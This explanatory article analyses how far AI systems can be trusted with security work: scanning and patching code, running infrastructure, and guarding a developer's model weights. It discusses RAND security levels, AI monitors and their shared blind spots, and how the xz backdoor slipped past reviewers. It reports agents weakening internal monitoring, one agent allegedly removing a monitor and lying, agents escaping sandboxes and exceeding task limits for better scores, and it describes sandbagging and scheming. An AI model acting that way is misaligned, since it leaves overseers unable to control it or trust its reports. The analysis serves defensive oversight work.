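Suppose a company asks an AI to scan a widely used library for flaws. The AI needs the public code, a sandbox with no internet access and a way to send a report to two engineers. If it reports a flaw that doesn't exist, the engineers lose an afternoon. If it misses a real one, the library is no less secure than before, although people may wrongly believe it is safe.

If the company asks the same AI to fix the flaws and release a new version, the AI also needs permission to change the code and publish the result. Publishing usually involves an account or key that users' computers trust, so a bad patch could reach every user before anyone reads it. An AI that builds the published package could also add something that never appeared in the repository, so users have to trust that the package matches the code. Hijacking becomes more dangerous too, because an instruction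 hidden in a bug report could lead the AI to publish harmful code as an official update.

The product from the first section gives a rough idea of how much more trust this takes. Assume the AI does 1,000 jobs a year and one in 1,000 goes badly wrong. These numbers and the others are invented.

| Job | Chance a harmful act escapes checks | Damage if it does | Expected harm per year | Harm rate needed to match scanning |
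|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan and report | 90% | $20,000 | $18,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Fix, with a person approving each release | 5% | $5 million | $250,000 | About 1 in 14,000 |
| Fix and release alone | 100% | $5 million | $5 million | About 1 in 280,000 |

The scan has the weakest check, because reviewers rarely notice when it misses a flaw, but its failures also do the least damage. If the AI could release without approval, it would have to go wrong about 280 times less often to keep the expected harm the same. Proving a rate that low would take far more than 1,000 jobs.

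But the $20,000 figure depends on the scanner being unable to send its findings to anyone except the engineers. If it has internet access, a hijacked scanner could pass a serious zero-day to an attacker, which could do as much damage as a harmful release. Much of the safety of scanning therefore comes from keeping the findings private.

The company can also divide the second job. The AI finds the flaw and drafts the patch, a different model attacks the patch, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it. A separate system then builds the package from the merged code and signs it, so the AI never has access to the signing key. The maintainer still has to understand the patch, and users wait longer for the fix.

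## Can an AI help guard the systems and model weights of the company that built it?

The most sensitive place to use a security AI is inside the company that built it. The company's systems hold the weights of the AI and its successors, and the company can't recall a stolen copy. An AI with access to those systems could help either prevent a theft or carry one out.

Thieves have a strong reason to want the weights. According to RAND (2024), an American research organisation, training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Someone who copied the weights of such a model could run it for less than half a cent per 750 words.

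Weights are also easier to protect than many other secrets. They can fill terabytes, which makes copying them slower and easier to notice, and most staff can use a model without reading the file. A company can encrypt the weights, keep them on a few servers, limit which programs can read them, and log every attempt to do so. It also needs locks and guards. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, including exploiting old software, bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. A strong defence against one may do nothing against another.

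Research methods are harder to guard than model weights because someone can reveal one in a short conversation, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out. In October 2026, authorities arrested a Saudi citizen accused of bugging an OpenAI conference room, according to 24 часа's *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic*.

An outsider, an employee or the AI itself could steal the model weights. Outsiders often pose as employees, so measures against dishonest staff also help against outsiders. An AI might send its weights to a computer outside the company. It might also secretly start an unmonitored copy of itself on the company's machines, which researchers call a rogue deployment. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) treats a misaligned model as a distinct kind of insider threat. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences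 against hostile states to cover much of this risk, but their first draft has no measures specifically for misaligned AI.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scale runs from SL1 to SL5, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should usually stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, regular software updates |
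| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive actions |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

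SL2 isn't meant to stop insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. In 2024, RAND thought no company could yet reach SL5.

The levels are based on interviews with 32 experts, who disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A company at SL4 is safer than one at SL2, but its rating doesn't guarantee that it would stop a particular attack.

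Abbey Chaver, of the funder Coefficient Giving, writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all refer to RAND's report in their safety policies. Outside critics have put the companies near the bottom of RAND's security scale. AI Lab Watch, which follows AI companies' safety practices, judged OpenAI's plans to be about SL2 or slightly better. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* makes a similar guess about OpenAI and finds Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 credible. These guesses are based on company documents and don't account for OpenAI's security work in late 2026.

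The companies may not have long to improve. Google DeepMind's policy recommends roughly SL4 security for models that can do AI research with almost no human involvement. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

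In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral broke into Anthropic's systems while testing its defences through a programme that rewards people for reporting flaws. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's researchers failed for several days, but its AI agents then got in within 12 hours through another company's business software. The agents reached sales, staff and IT records, but not source code or weights. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Cathedral had broken the programme's rules.

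We can learn little from the break-in about how well Anthropic protects its weights, since the agents never reached them. But according to Inc. Russia, they reached staff messages about Anthropic's most advanced models, so ordinary office software can expose research secrets even when the weights are safe.

### Cheap labour for tedious security work

In Redwood Research's *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* (2024), Buck Shlegeris argues that cheap AI labour could let companies afford many good security practices they now skip. This differs from the usual expectation that AI will improve security by finding flaws in software. Companies skip these practices because they take too much work, or because the people who carry them out would need watching too. Shlegeris describes four ways to use AI labour for security.

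An AI could review everything staff do on sensitive systems, reading each command an engineer types before it runs. It would block very suspicious commands and alert someone else at the company. It would let slightly odd commands run but quietly mark them for review. Companies already require a second person's approval for some actions, but paying people to check every command would cost far too much.

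An AI could also do sensitive tasks in place of staff. Administrators would describe what they need in plain English, and the AI would write and run the commands. A dishonest administrator should find it harder to hide something malicious in a plain-English request than in a command.

The third use is setting much finer permissions. SELinux, a set of security tools for Linux, lets a company specify in detail what each program may do. Few organisations outside the military use it because it is tedious to set up. Someone might have to write 100 lines of rules for one script, run it, see what fails, and correct the rules. An AI could do this quickly.

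Finally, an AI could investigate suspicious events. Security software already detects many of them, but people often lack the time to read the relevant code and work out what happened.

Staff might try to trick the AI, but a spy inside a company can't keep trying the way a stranger on the internet can. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, and the company notices half of the failures and fires the spy, the spy has about a 2% chance of ever succeeding. Shlegeris concedes that a spy could practise at home on publicly available models. This seems a good reason for a company not to guard itself with exactly the model it sells to the public.

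Shlegeris is very unsure how much these measures would reduce the overall risk, but he thinks they could make it much harder for insiders to take large amounts of data.

### If the AI can't be trusted

The argument assumes that the AI isn't trying to undermine the measures. Shlegeris calls models that meet this assumption "trusted" and suggests using them to watch untrusted models as well as staff. He thinks most of the argument holds even if the company suspects its models, as long as it also runs sting operations, which give an AI staged opportunities to misbehave. Some of the four uses depend on the assumption much more than others.

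Reviewing commands depends least on the AI's alignment, as long as the AI's review is added to the company's human checks. If a disloyal AI doesn't flag a harmful command, the company is about as safe as it was before the AI was added. The company is less safe if it has dropped its human checks to save money.

An AI can also write permissions fairly safely, because people can read the rules and ordinary software enforces them. A simple program could compare each new set of rules with the old one and reject any that adds permissions, unless a person approves it. The AI could still do harm by removing permissions, such as the security team's access to the logs, so a person should also approve changes to that team's accounts.

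Investigating alerts is riskier, because a disloyal AI could dismiss the one alert that matters. People can recheck a random sample of dismissed alerts and stage break-ins to see whether the AI reports them. But these checks, like tests that plant flaws in code, could easily miss a single important omission.

Replacing staff depends on the assumption most, because the AI gains all the access that the staff lose. Even so, the AI doesn't have to be perfectly trustworthy to be an improvement. Imagine that 40 administrators can each change who has access to the weights, and that each has a 0.1% chance of being a spy. The chance that at least one is a spy is about 4%:

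1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 0.04

Giving the work to the AI makes a disloyal administrator less likely if the AI has less than a 4% chance of being disloyal. But nobody can estimate an AI's loyalty that precisely, and a disloyal AI might do more damage than one spy, because it handles every request. The company can reduce the damage by letting the AI choose only from a short list of approved actions, none of which copies the weights.

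### What AI companies already do

OpenAI has described its own practice in the most detail. In 2026 it declared an internal "code red" and had more than 250 people use its models to look for flaws in over 100 areas of its systems, according to OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*. They resolved 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. The company is now turning this sprint into a permanent operation called the Defense Factory. AI agents list the company's systems, search them for flaws, try to trigger each flaw in a temporary copy, find the team responsible and draft a patch. People review the changes that matter most.

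The agents identified 37% of the findings as duplicates, and OpenAI says it reproduced 19.5% of findings on running software. After this test, the false-positive rate was 0.81%. OpenAI later withdrew 0.53% of the fixes.

Those last two rates are low, but they include only the errors that somebody noticed. None of the figures measures how many flaws the agents missed. The 19.5% is also hard to interpret, since a real flaw may not appear in the temporary copy if the copy lacks something the live system has.

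OpenAI also found that teams had merged some fixes but not yet installed them everywhere. The Japanese edition of the same page, OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, includes a chart of urgent and high-priority findings over five weeks. According to a note, marking a finding as complete doesn't mean anyone independently verified the fix on the live system. The number of completed findings is therefore a better measure of how much work OpenAI did than of how much safer it became.

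OpenAI is also connecting some of the alerts its AI triages to limited automatic responses, while people still make the high-impact decisions, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026).

On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced another sprint, with Cathedral. Cathedral's experts will look for weaknesses and check whether fixes work, according to Centrum.cz's *Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí* (2026). This could help with the problem of unverified fixes, but Cathedral will use OpenAI's own models, according to KultureGeek's *OpenAI s'allie à d'anciens cyber-agents du DOGE pour renforcer sa sécurité*, so it may miss some of the same flaws.

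OpenAI also raised its rewards for outside researchers who report flaws, paying up to $172,000 for an exceptional one. These researchers can choose their own tools, so they may be better than Cathedral at finding flaws that OpenAI's models miss.

OpenAI also uses its strongest models to test the barriers meant to contain them. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), teams of models try to reach the internet, escape their sandboxes or contact agents they should be isolated from. The company says it relies heavily on containment during research because it can't yet fully rely on alignment.

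Anthropic and Google have said much less about using AI to guard their own systems. Anthropic said its monitoring had noticed Cathedral, but didn't say whether an AI was involved. OpenAI names Google among the companies exploring an approach like the Defense Factory, but links to Google's work on the Chrome browser. Securing Chrome protects its users, but isn't the same as guarding the servers that hold Google's model weights.

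### When the guard resembles what it guards

An AI company's best guard for its model weights will often be the model itself or a closely related one. Copies and closely related models tend to miss the same things, as they do when searching for flaws.

This makes a second guard much less useful. Let m be the chance that one guard misses an attack, and s the share of those misses that the second guard is certain to repeat. If the guards otherwise fail independently:

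chance that both miss = s × m + (1 − s) × m²

If two guards each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5%. If the guards are identical and always make the same mistakes, both miss the full 10%, so the second adds no protection, and neither would a thousand more copies. A thousand human guards would share some blind spots too, but they would at least differ in training and experience.

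A company could estimate s by giving both guards the same staged attacks and counting how many they both miss. But the estimate would cover only honest mistakes, because two copies of a disloyal model might behave well in the test and then both ignore a real theft.

A guard also learns how the defences work. It has to know what counts as suspicious, and over time it sees which attacks succeed. OpenAI discards its agents' working environments after each run, but the agents also read and add to a shared description of the company's systems, so that later agents don't have to start over. A disloyal agent could use that description to learn how the systems are laid out.

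If a company trains its next model on records of an AI guard's work, the new model may learn how the company would try to catch it misbehaving. Leaving these records out would make the new model a slightly worse guard but would protect the company's tests, which seems a good trade.

The problem is clearest when a model tests its own containment. If it escapes, people learn about a weakness they can fix, but if it fails, the barrier may be strong or the model may have held back. OpenAI's tests are therefore a good way to find weak barriers but poor evidence that the remaining ones are strong.

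These worries have some basis in practice. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened parts of the company's internal monitoring during coding work. OpenAI doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation, and the incidents don't show that either agent was trying to protect another AI.

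### Using a different model

Using an unrelated model as the guard should reduce the risk of shared mistakes and shared hidden aims. Thiergart and colleagues apply a similar rule to hardware. They require data travelling between buildings to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one device doesn't expose the data.

This rule is harder to follow with AI. If OpenAI used Anthropic's model as a guard, the model would read OpenAI's secrets, and Anthropic might be able to see them unless OpenAI could run the model on its own machines. OpenAI could download an open-weight model instead, but it would be less capable, and its developer might have trained hidden behaviour into it. Different companies also train their models on much of the same text, so the models probably share some mistakes.

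Still, an open-weight model that can only raise alerts seems a useful second guard. If it is disloyal but can't send out what it reads, the worst it can do is miss attacks or waste people's time with false alarms.

### Using an older model

A company has had longer to study an older model, which may also be too weak to carry out a complicated plot. Shlegeris leaves open, as a topic for research, whether today's models would be capable enough if they turned out to be the most trustworthy ones anyone ever builds.

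The answer probably depends on the task. An older model could notice when an account that has never accessed the weights starts reading them. It would be much worse at finding a subtle trap in code written by a stronger model. An older model is also cheaper to run, which matters because monitoring is expensive. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its most capable models takes about 20% as much computing power as running them, according to Профиль's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*.

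An older model makes most sense as a guard when its job is to answer narrow questions with clear answers, because age alone doesn't make a model loyal or hard to trick.

### Enforcing fixed rules outside the AI

Some protections work however clever or disloyal the AI is. One is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If the weights fill two terabytes and the hardware lets out one megabyte per second, copying them takes at least 23 days, even if nothing else uses the connection. At about four bytes per token (a word or part of a word), the same limit would still let the model send its users 250,000 tokens per second.

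Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were very effective and would hardly affect normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive. Thiergart and colleagues require such a limit in their draft, although they accept it might prevent a company from training a single model across distant sites.

A limit like this doesn't stop a rogue deployment inside the company, because the weights never have to leave. It also doesn't protect a research idea short enough to fit in one message.

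Other rules cover some of these gaps. Thiergart and colleagues allow only code that people have tested and signed to run near the weights, which would make it harder to run a rogue deployment there. They also run AI models' research experiments in a separate area. US agencies recommend sending agents' network traffic through a monitored gateway, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*.

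Fixed rules aren't enough to determine whether an unusual action is legitimate, and the software that enforces them may have flaws. An AI can help by suggesting rules and looking for gaps in them. But the rules protect a company from a disloyal AI only if the AI can't change them.

### Leaving the keys with people

The last option is to have people hold the keys that decrypt the weights, approve code or switch off monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues require two authorised people for critical operations involving the most sensitive models, so a dishonest employee can't carry one out alone, and an AI can't do so by deceiving just one person.

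A large AI company may load weights onto new servers too many times a day for people to consider each load properly. People can instead approve the loading program, and approve it again whenever someone changes it.

Custody also depends on keyholders understanding what they approve. If both read only an AI's summary of a change, the AI strongly influences their decision. At least one of them should look at the change itself, or at an analysis by an unrelated model. Keyholders can also take bribes or give in to threats.

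Encryption protects stored weights, but they have to be decrypted for the model to run. RAND's experts therefore favoured confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data while it is being processed. Thiergart and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that commercial AI chips did not yet provide what SL5 would require.

An AI guard can read logs, flag odd commands and suggest tighter permissions without being able to take the weights by itself, if people hold the keys and hardware limits how fast data can leave. It could still hide someone else's break-in, so a person or an unrelated model should check a sample of the events it labels harmless.

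## Which failures of alignment would matter, and for which job?

An AI that scans a public software library has to search thoroughly and report honestly, but it holds no credentials it could give to an attacker. An AI that runs a company's servers needs more good qualities, and people can check fewer of them. Checks are weakest against deliberate harm, and in one well-documented case, a trusted human contributor did such harm.

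### The xz backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of tools for compressing files. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), nearly 30,000 software packages relied on it in Debian and Ubuntu, two widely used versions of Linux. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, ran it as an unpaid hobby.

In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful patches to the xz project. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how several accounts, probably fake, then complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed its maintainer, Lasse Collin, to share control. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and The Intercept (2024) reported that these changes needed nobody else's approval.

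In February 2024 Jia Tan hid a backdoor in two of XZ Utils' test files. Testing a compression tool requires damaged files, which look like random bytes, so reviewers rarely examine them. The script that extracted the hidden code was in the release package but not in the public repository. On many Linux servers, the program that handles remote logins loads part of XZ Utils, so the backdoor could have let anyone with the attacker's secret key run commands on those servers without logging in.

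In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024), a database developer at Microsoft, describes finding the xz backdoor after he noticed that remote logins were using a lot of processing power and that Valgrind, a tool that detects memory misuse, was reporting errors. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. When he found the backdoor, the compromised versions of xz had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, call the discovery lucky and know of no case of anyone using the backdoor.

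Reviewers and testers had several chances to stop the attack:

- Google's OSS-Fuzz service fuzzed XZ Utils. In March 2023 Jia Tan arranged to receive the resulting bug reports, and in July switched off, for those tests only, a feature that the backdoor later used. The stated reason was technical and plausible.
- In late February 2024 Jia Tan put a typing error into a small program that checks whether a computer supports Landlock, a Linux feature that limits what a program can do. The error made the answer always "no". Collin seems to have overlooked it when he accepted the change.
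- When Valgrind began reporting errors in March, Jia Tan published a false fix, then replaced the test files and claimed that the new ones would be easier to reproduce. They contained a repaired backdoor.
- Someone who read every line in the repository would still not have seen the script in the release package. Such packages normally contain extra files, so the difference didn't look suspicious.

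The backdoor also stayed inactive in many settings where someone might have tested it. It entered the library only when someone built a Debian or Red Hat-style package for ordinary 64-bit PCs, and it appeared to detect some debugging tools.

A longer trial period would not have helped. Przymus and Durieux counted eight malicious changes in Jia Tan's 29 months of work, all of them in 2024, so someone who reviewed everything at the end of 2023 would have found none. One change from November 2021 looks suspicious in hindsight, but *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) couldn't establish whether it was connected. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) reports that Jia Tan wrote over 500 patches for several projects. In XZ Utils, most of the work was on documentation and translations. Przymus and Durieux say this kind of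 behaviour is often indistinguishable from that of a skilled, enthusiastic volunteer. They also expect language models to make such a record easier to build, and suggest crediting automated changes to the tool so that a person can't earn trust with them.

Some of the gaps are easy to close. A project can build its releases directly from the repository, as Arch Linux began doing for XZ Utils on the day Freund raised the alarm. It can also require the program that generated each test file, though people had made some of the older files by hand. *Human-Certified Module Repositories* proposes review by several people and a trial run of each component in a sandbox. To catch the XZ backdoor, the sandbox would have had to imitate a Debian or Red Hat build closely, because the backdoor did nothing elsewhere.

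### Why deliberate harm differs from error

Accidental flaws are scattered through the code, while a hostile author chooses where to put one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of changes are ordinary code, where reviewers catch 99% of flaws. The other 10% are test files and build scripts, where reviewers catch 40%. They would miss about 7% of accidental flaws:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%

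But if a hostile author puts every flaw in the test files, reviewers would miss 60% of them. Perfect review of ordinary code would reduce the share of accidental flaws missed to 6%, but reviewers would still miss just as many planted ones. The project would gain more by improving review of the test files, where it is weakest.

A hostile author can also combine changes that look harmless separately. The xz backdoor needed hidden code, a script to extract it, and a feature that let that code take over part of the login program. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing by accident, all three would appear together one time in a billion. But an attacker can write all three deliberately, and a reviewer who sees only one may have no reason for alarm.

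Accidents don't react to an investigation either. Jia Tan responded to the Valgrind errors by releasing a new version within five days.

A hostile author has little reason to try often, because one flaw is enough. If each flaw had a 60% chance of getting past reviewers, an author who planted five would have a 99% chance of getting at least one through, but only an 8% chance of getting all five through undetected. A patient author would therefore plant one flaw in the best place and otherwise do honest work.

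Accidental and planted flaws are alike in some ways. Programmers make more errors in complicated code, which is often important, and an attacker can exploit an accidental flaw just as well as a planted one. But the attacker has to find the accidental flaw first, whereas whoever planted a flaw already knows about it.

### Seven properties a security AI needs

Honest reporting means that what the AI tells people matches what it has done and found. A dishonest AI might test a patch on one of four supported versions and report that all four passed. A test system that keeps its own record would expose this, but no record would show that the AI had noticed something wrong with a function it called safe.

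An AI stays within scope if it accesses only the systems and takes only the actions that its task authorises. Suppose an AI testing a login page finds an administrator's password in a log and uses it to look through the payroll database, to see how serious the leak is. It may be trying to help, but nobody authorised it to do that. A network barrier can block the attempt, and an activity log can reveal it. But if the AI's permissions cover payroll, the barrier won't stop it and the log entry will look routine.

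An AI that gives full effort doesn't sandbag, meaning it doesn't deliberately perform below its ability. A sandbagging AI might search most of a program thoroughly but only skim the code that handles passwords. Planting known flaws in the code would probably expose an AI that did this habitually, but could easily miss one that did it only once.

The AI must not plant flaws in what it writes. A patch could fix one memory error and weaken a length check elsewhere, or include a test file that hides malicious code, as Jia Tan's did. An independent reviewer or a different model that attacks the patch should catch many such flaws, but only if they examine the test files and build scripts too.

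The AI also has to keep its findings confidential until a fix is ready. It might ask about a puzzling function on a programming forum and give the flaw away. Cutting off its internet access prevents this leak, but the AI still has to send its findings to somebody. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) reports that in June 2026, Anthropic's dashboard listed 1,596 reported vulnerabilities, of which 97 had patches. A leak at that point could have exposed well over a thousand unpatched flaws.

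The AI must also refuse requests from people who have no authority over it. A caller might claim to be a director who is locked out on a business trip and needs a new password. Software can verify the caller's identity before the AI sees the request, which stops most strangers but not a real employee who asks for something improper. Persistent, plausible pressure worked on Collin, and it might work on a model trained to be helpful.

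Finally, the AI has to serve the right parties when their interests conflict. A company's AI might find a flaw in a library that the company's rivals also use. The company could patch its own copy and wait a month before telling the maintainers. Its biggest customers might want to hear first, and so might a spy agency. Under coordinated disclosure, the maintainers hear first and usually get about 90 days to fix the flaw before it is made public. The Atlantic Council warns AI companies against using their findings as leverage to win business contracts.

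A dated ledger can show a delay, but people have to decide in advance who should be told first. An AI that always obeys its owner would follow an improper order to keep quiet, so obedience can itself be a failure of alignment in this case.

### Which job needs which property

The marks in this table are this reference's own analysis. "Checks" means ordinary checks can provide nearly all of the protection needed, "shared" means alignment has to provide part of it, and "alignment" means alignment has to provide most of it.

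| Property | Scanning public code | Writing patches for review | Running infrastructure | Guarding weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | Shared | Checks | Shared | Alignment |
| Staying within scope | Checks | Checks | Shared | Checks |
| Full effort | Shared | Checks | Shared | Alignment |
| No planted flaws | Checks | Shared | Alignment | Checks |
| Confidential findings | Checks | Shared | Shared | Shared |
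| Refusing unauthorised people | Checks | Checks | Shared | Shared |
| Serving the right parties | Checks | Checks | Shared | Shared |

The marks assume sensible arrangements. The scanner works in a sandbox without internet access, and people send out its reports. Maintainers approve every patch. The infrastructure AI can change live systems within set limits. The AI that guards weights reads logs, raises alerts and suggests permissions, but people control access.

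When an AI scans code for flaws, people can confirm a flaw it reports but not a claim that the code has none, so they rely partly on its alignment for an honest report and a thorough search. They rely on it less than they otherwise would because the code is public and others can search it too. The sandbox keeps the AI within scope and its findings private. The AI writes no code for release and takes requests only from the engineers who run it, and those engineers decide whom to tell about a flaw.

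When the AI writes patches, a reviewer can rerun the tests, so false claims about the results are easy to expose. A careless patch leaves a known flaw open to further attack. Because the AI can only propose changes, it can't do much outside its scope or release anything at a stranger's request, and people control when the fix becomes public. Planted flaws are harder to rule out, since the xz attack got past several kinds of check. Confidentiality also depends partly on the AI's alignment, because building a project often requires downloading other software, which makes it harder to keep the AI off the internet.

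When an AI runs infrastructure, checks alone can't ensure any of the required properties. The AI needs broad permissions and network connections, so barriers can't prevent every leak or action outside its scope. Staff send it requests all day, and verifying their identity doesn't show which requests are proper. Other tools can confirm that an update is installed, and staged break-ins can test the AI's effort, but neither shows whether it was right to dismiss a particular alert. The company might also order the AI to conceal a break-in from customers, and a separate copy of the logs would reveal this only if an investigator knew to look. Preventing planted flaws depends mostly on alignment, because one extra account among thousands of legitimate changes would be enough, and it would work before anyone reviewed it.

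Guarding weights depends on fewer properties, but more heavily on honesty and effort. Those two depend mostly on alignment, because the AI could ignore a single theft and nobody can recall the stolen copy. With read-only access, the AI can't do much outside its scope, and people can reject any unsafe permission it suggests. Confidentiality depends partly on hardware and partly on alignment, because hardware can limit how quickly the weights leave, but the AI could describe a gap in the defences in one message. A stranger can't get keys from an AI that doesn't hold them, but might persuade it to overlook something. If a senior manager makes an illicit copy, sending every alert to several people helps only if the AI raises an alert.

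Several of the "checks" marks also depend on the sandbox holding. A model that is good at finding flaws may find one in its own sandbox, as OpenAI's agents did before they reached Hugging Face. For such a model, those marks should be "shared".

### How much alignment is enough?

Some writers think narrow honesty and obedience are enough if the task is limited. *Task AGI*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a system that follows human orders, each of which takes limited effort to complete. It can ask when an order is unclear, and it needs only as much power as the task requires. People also have less to specify, since describing how to cure cancer without killing patients is hard but probably easier than describing everything people value. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* similarly argues that the properties an AI needs depend on its use, and lists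 improving cybersecurity separately from broadly shaping the future. Patching a known flaw is a good example of a limited task.

But an obedient AI is only as trustworthy as the people who command it. *Task AGI* accepts that such a system would be a continuing temptation to its users. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* expects the first AGIs to take orders and says that people in charge of AGI projects like power. This matters little for an AI that drafts patches for maintainers to read, but it is a serious problem for an AI that knows of a thousand unpatched flaws, because its owner could order it to keep the most useful ones secret.

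Lee (2026) lists four requirements for AI that would automate safety research, and puts the absence of scheming first. A scheming AI pretends to be aligned while pursuing an aim of its own. This could undermine confidence in the other three requirements, especially if the evidence for them comes from watching the AI's behaviour. Lee thinks approximately correct goals are enough, and that training tends to produce them unless the AI develops a hidden goal that leads it to resist training.

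The difference between deliberate harm and error supports this view. If an AI has no hidden aims, its failures are closer to accidents, and testers can estimate how often they happen. The three properties marked "alignment" in the table would then be much easier to check.

It is hard to confirm that an AI has no hidden aim. *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls the central problem "generalization without room for mistakes", because an AI has to reject catastrophic options even though people can't safely test directly whether it would. A company can stage a fake theft of its model's weights, but a capable model might recognise the test, much as the xz backdoor detected debugging tools. Lee mentions an experiment in which a person working with an AI auditor identified all three models that researchers had trained to commit sabotage, while the AI auditor alone found only one. This is encouraging,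 but three models is a small sample, and an aim that arose by accident might be harder to spot. Even an AI without hidden aims can stray outside its scope or give a password to a convincing stranger.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, doubts that an AI can be both useful enough and safe enough. He does favour limited tasks, and argues in *Minimality principle* (2017) that the first sufficiently advanced AI should carry out the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking. But he warns in *Limited AGI* (2017) that an AI's abilities are harder to limit than they look, because skill in one area often comes from more general ability.

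*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that nobody has named a "pivotal weak act", meaning something that an AI too weak to be dangerous could do to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. On this view, an AI that patches libraries might be safe but wouldn't stop others from building a dangerous AI, and an AI that could stop them would be too dangerous to run. Security work supports part of this argument, since an AI that can find flaws in a library can use the same skill to find flaws in the sandbox meant to contain it.

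However, security work can be worth doing without being pivotal. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* accepts Yudkowsky's claim about weak acts but argues that many institutions could together reach the same outcome without a single decisive act. *AI for AI safety* describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to help greatly with safety but not yet able to overpower people. Today's models find flaws in software libraries while people can still supervise them. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger against expecting the same arrangement to work once an AI is far more capable than its supervisors.

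A company could also treat the AI like any employee who might be dishonest. Banks hire clerks without knowing their deepest values, and rely on limited access, second signatures and audits. Shlegeris's essay for Redwood Research comes close to this view, since it extends his measures against spies to untrusted models and adds sting operations. A model may even be easier to contain than a spy, because the company can probably monitor it at all times and keep it from learning the latest ways to trick a monitor. The company can also withhold from the monitor any text that the model was free to write.

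The comparison with staff has limits. Fear of prison deters many clerks, but nobody can count on it to deter an AI, and thousands of copies of an AI may share the same aim. Jia Tan's success against XZ Utils is little evidence that ordinary precautions fail, because the project had hardly any. One overworked volunteer shared control with a stranger, who could then change the code without anyone else's approval.

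Przymus and Durieux point out that maintainers who scrutinise volunteers too closely risk driving them away. An AI won't leave because a reviewer keeps asking it to explain its work, so people can treat it with more suspicion than a colleague would tolerate. Precautions against malicious insiders are therefore a good basis for overseeing an AI that scans and patches code. They offer less protection when an AI runs live systems or guards model weights, because a single dishonest act can do lasting damage before anyone reviews it.

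### Does the AI need to share human values?

Most of these writers think an AI doesn't need to agree fully with human values to do limited work. An AI that repairs an archive tool has to understand and respect the rule that files stay inside their folder, but it doesn't need a particular view on euthanasia or taxes. Companies already employ human security engineers who don't share all of one another's values.

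An AI could even want something that nobody intended. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* compares this to hunger, which isn't an "aligned" motive but is compatible with being a good person. Almost anyone would lie or steal if that were the only way to eat, so most societies try to make sure people can eat without doing so. Similarly, a company could tolerate an odd preference in its AI, such as a liking for high test scores, if honest work satisfies it. The preference becomes dangerous when breaking a rule is the easier way to get a high score, and an AI that knows how to break into systems has more ways to cheat.

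An AI's values matter more when it has to serve the right parties. No rules will cover every question about who should be told first about a security flaw, or every improper order from a manager. The AI needs some sense of fairness to handle such cases, roughly what people expect of an honest accountant, and it should refer the hard ones to a person.

Some critics argue that a specialised system powerful enough to protect the world would be dangerous to people unless it also cared about them, so limiting its task doesn't remove the need for shared values. This is a reasonable worry about an AI that nobody can stop, but an AI that drafts patches has no effect on users until a maintainer accepts a patch.

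The AI needs better judgement when people hand over decisions as well as tasks. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers letting AIs do virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. Much of that work is open-ended and extremely hard to check. None of the four jobs in the table requires that much trust, but a company moves towards it by letting its infrastructure AI set its own priorities and approve exceptions to its own limits.

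## How have AI systems behaved when given security tasks?

Most public evidence comes from tests of how well models can attack, in which developers turn off some safeguards to measure a model's full skill. In several of these tests in 2026, agents went beyond the limits of their tasks, often knowingly. In the best-documented case, they did so mainly to get a better score.

### The attack on Hugging Face

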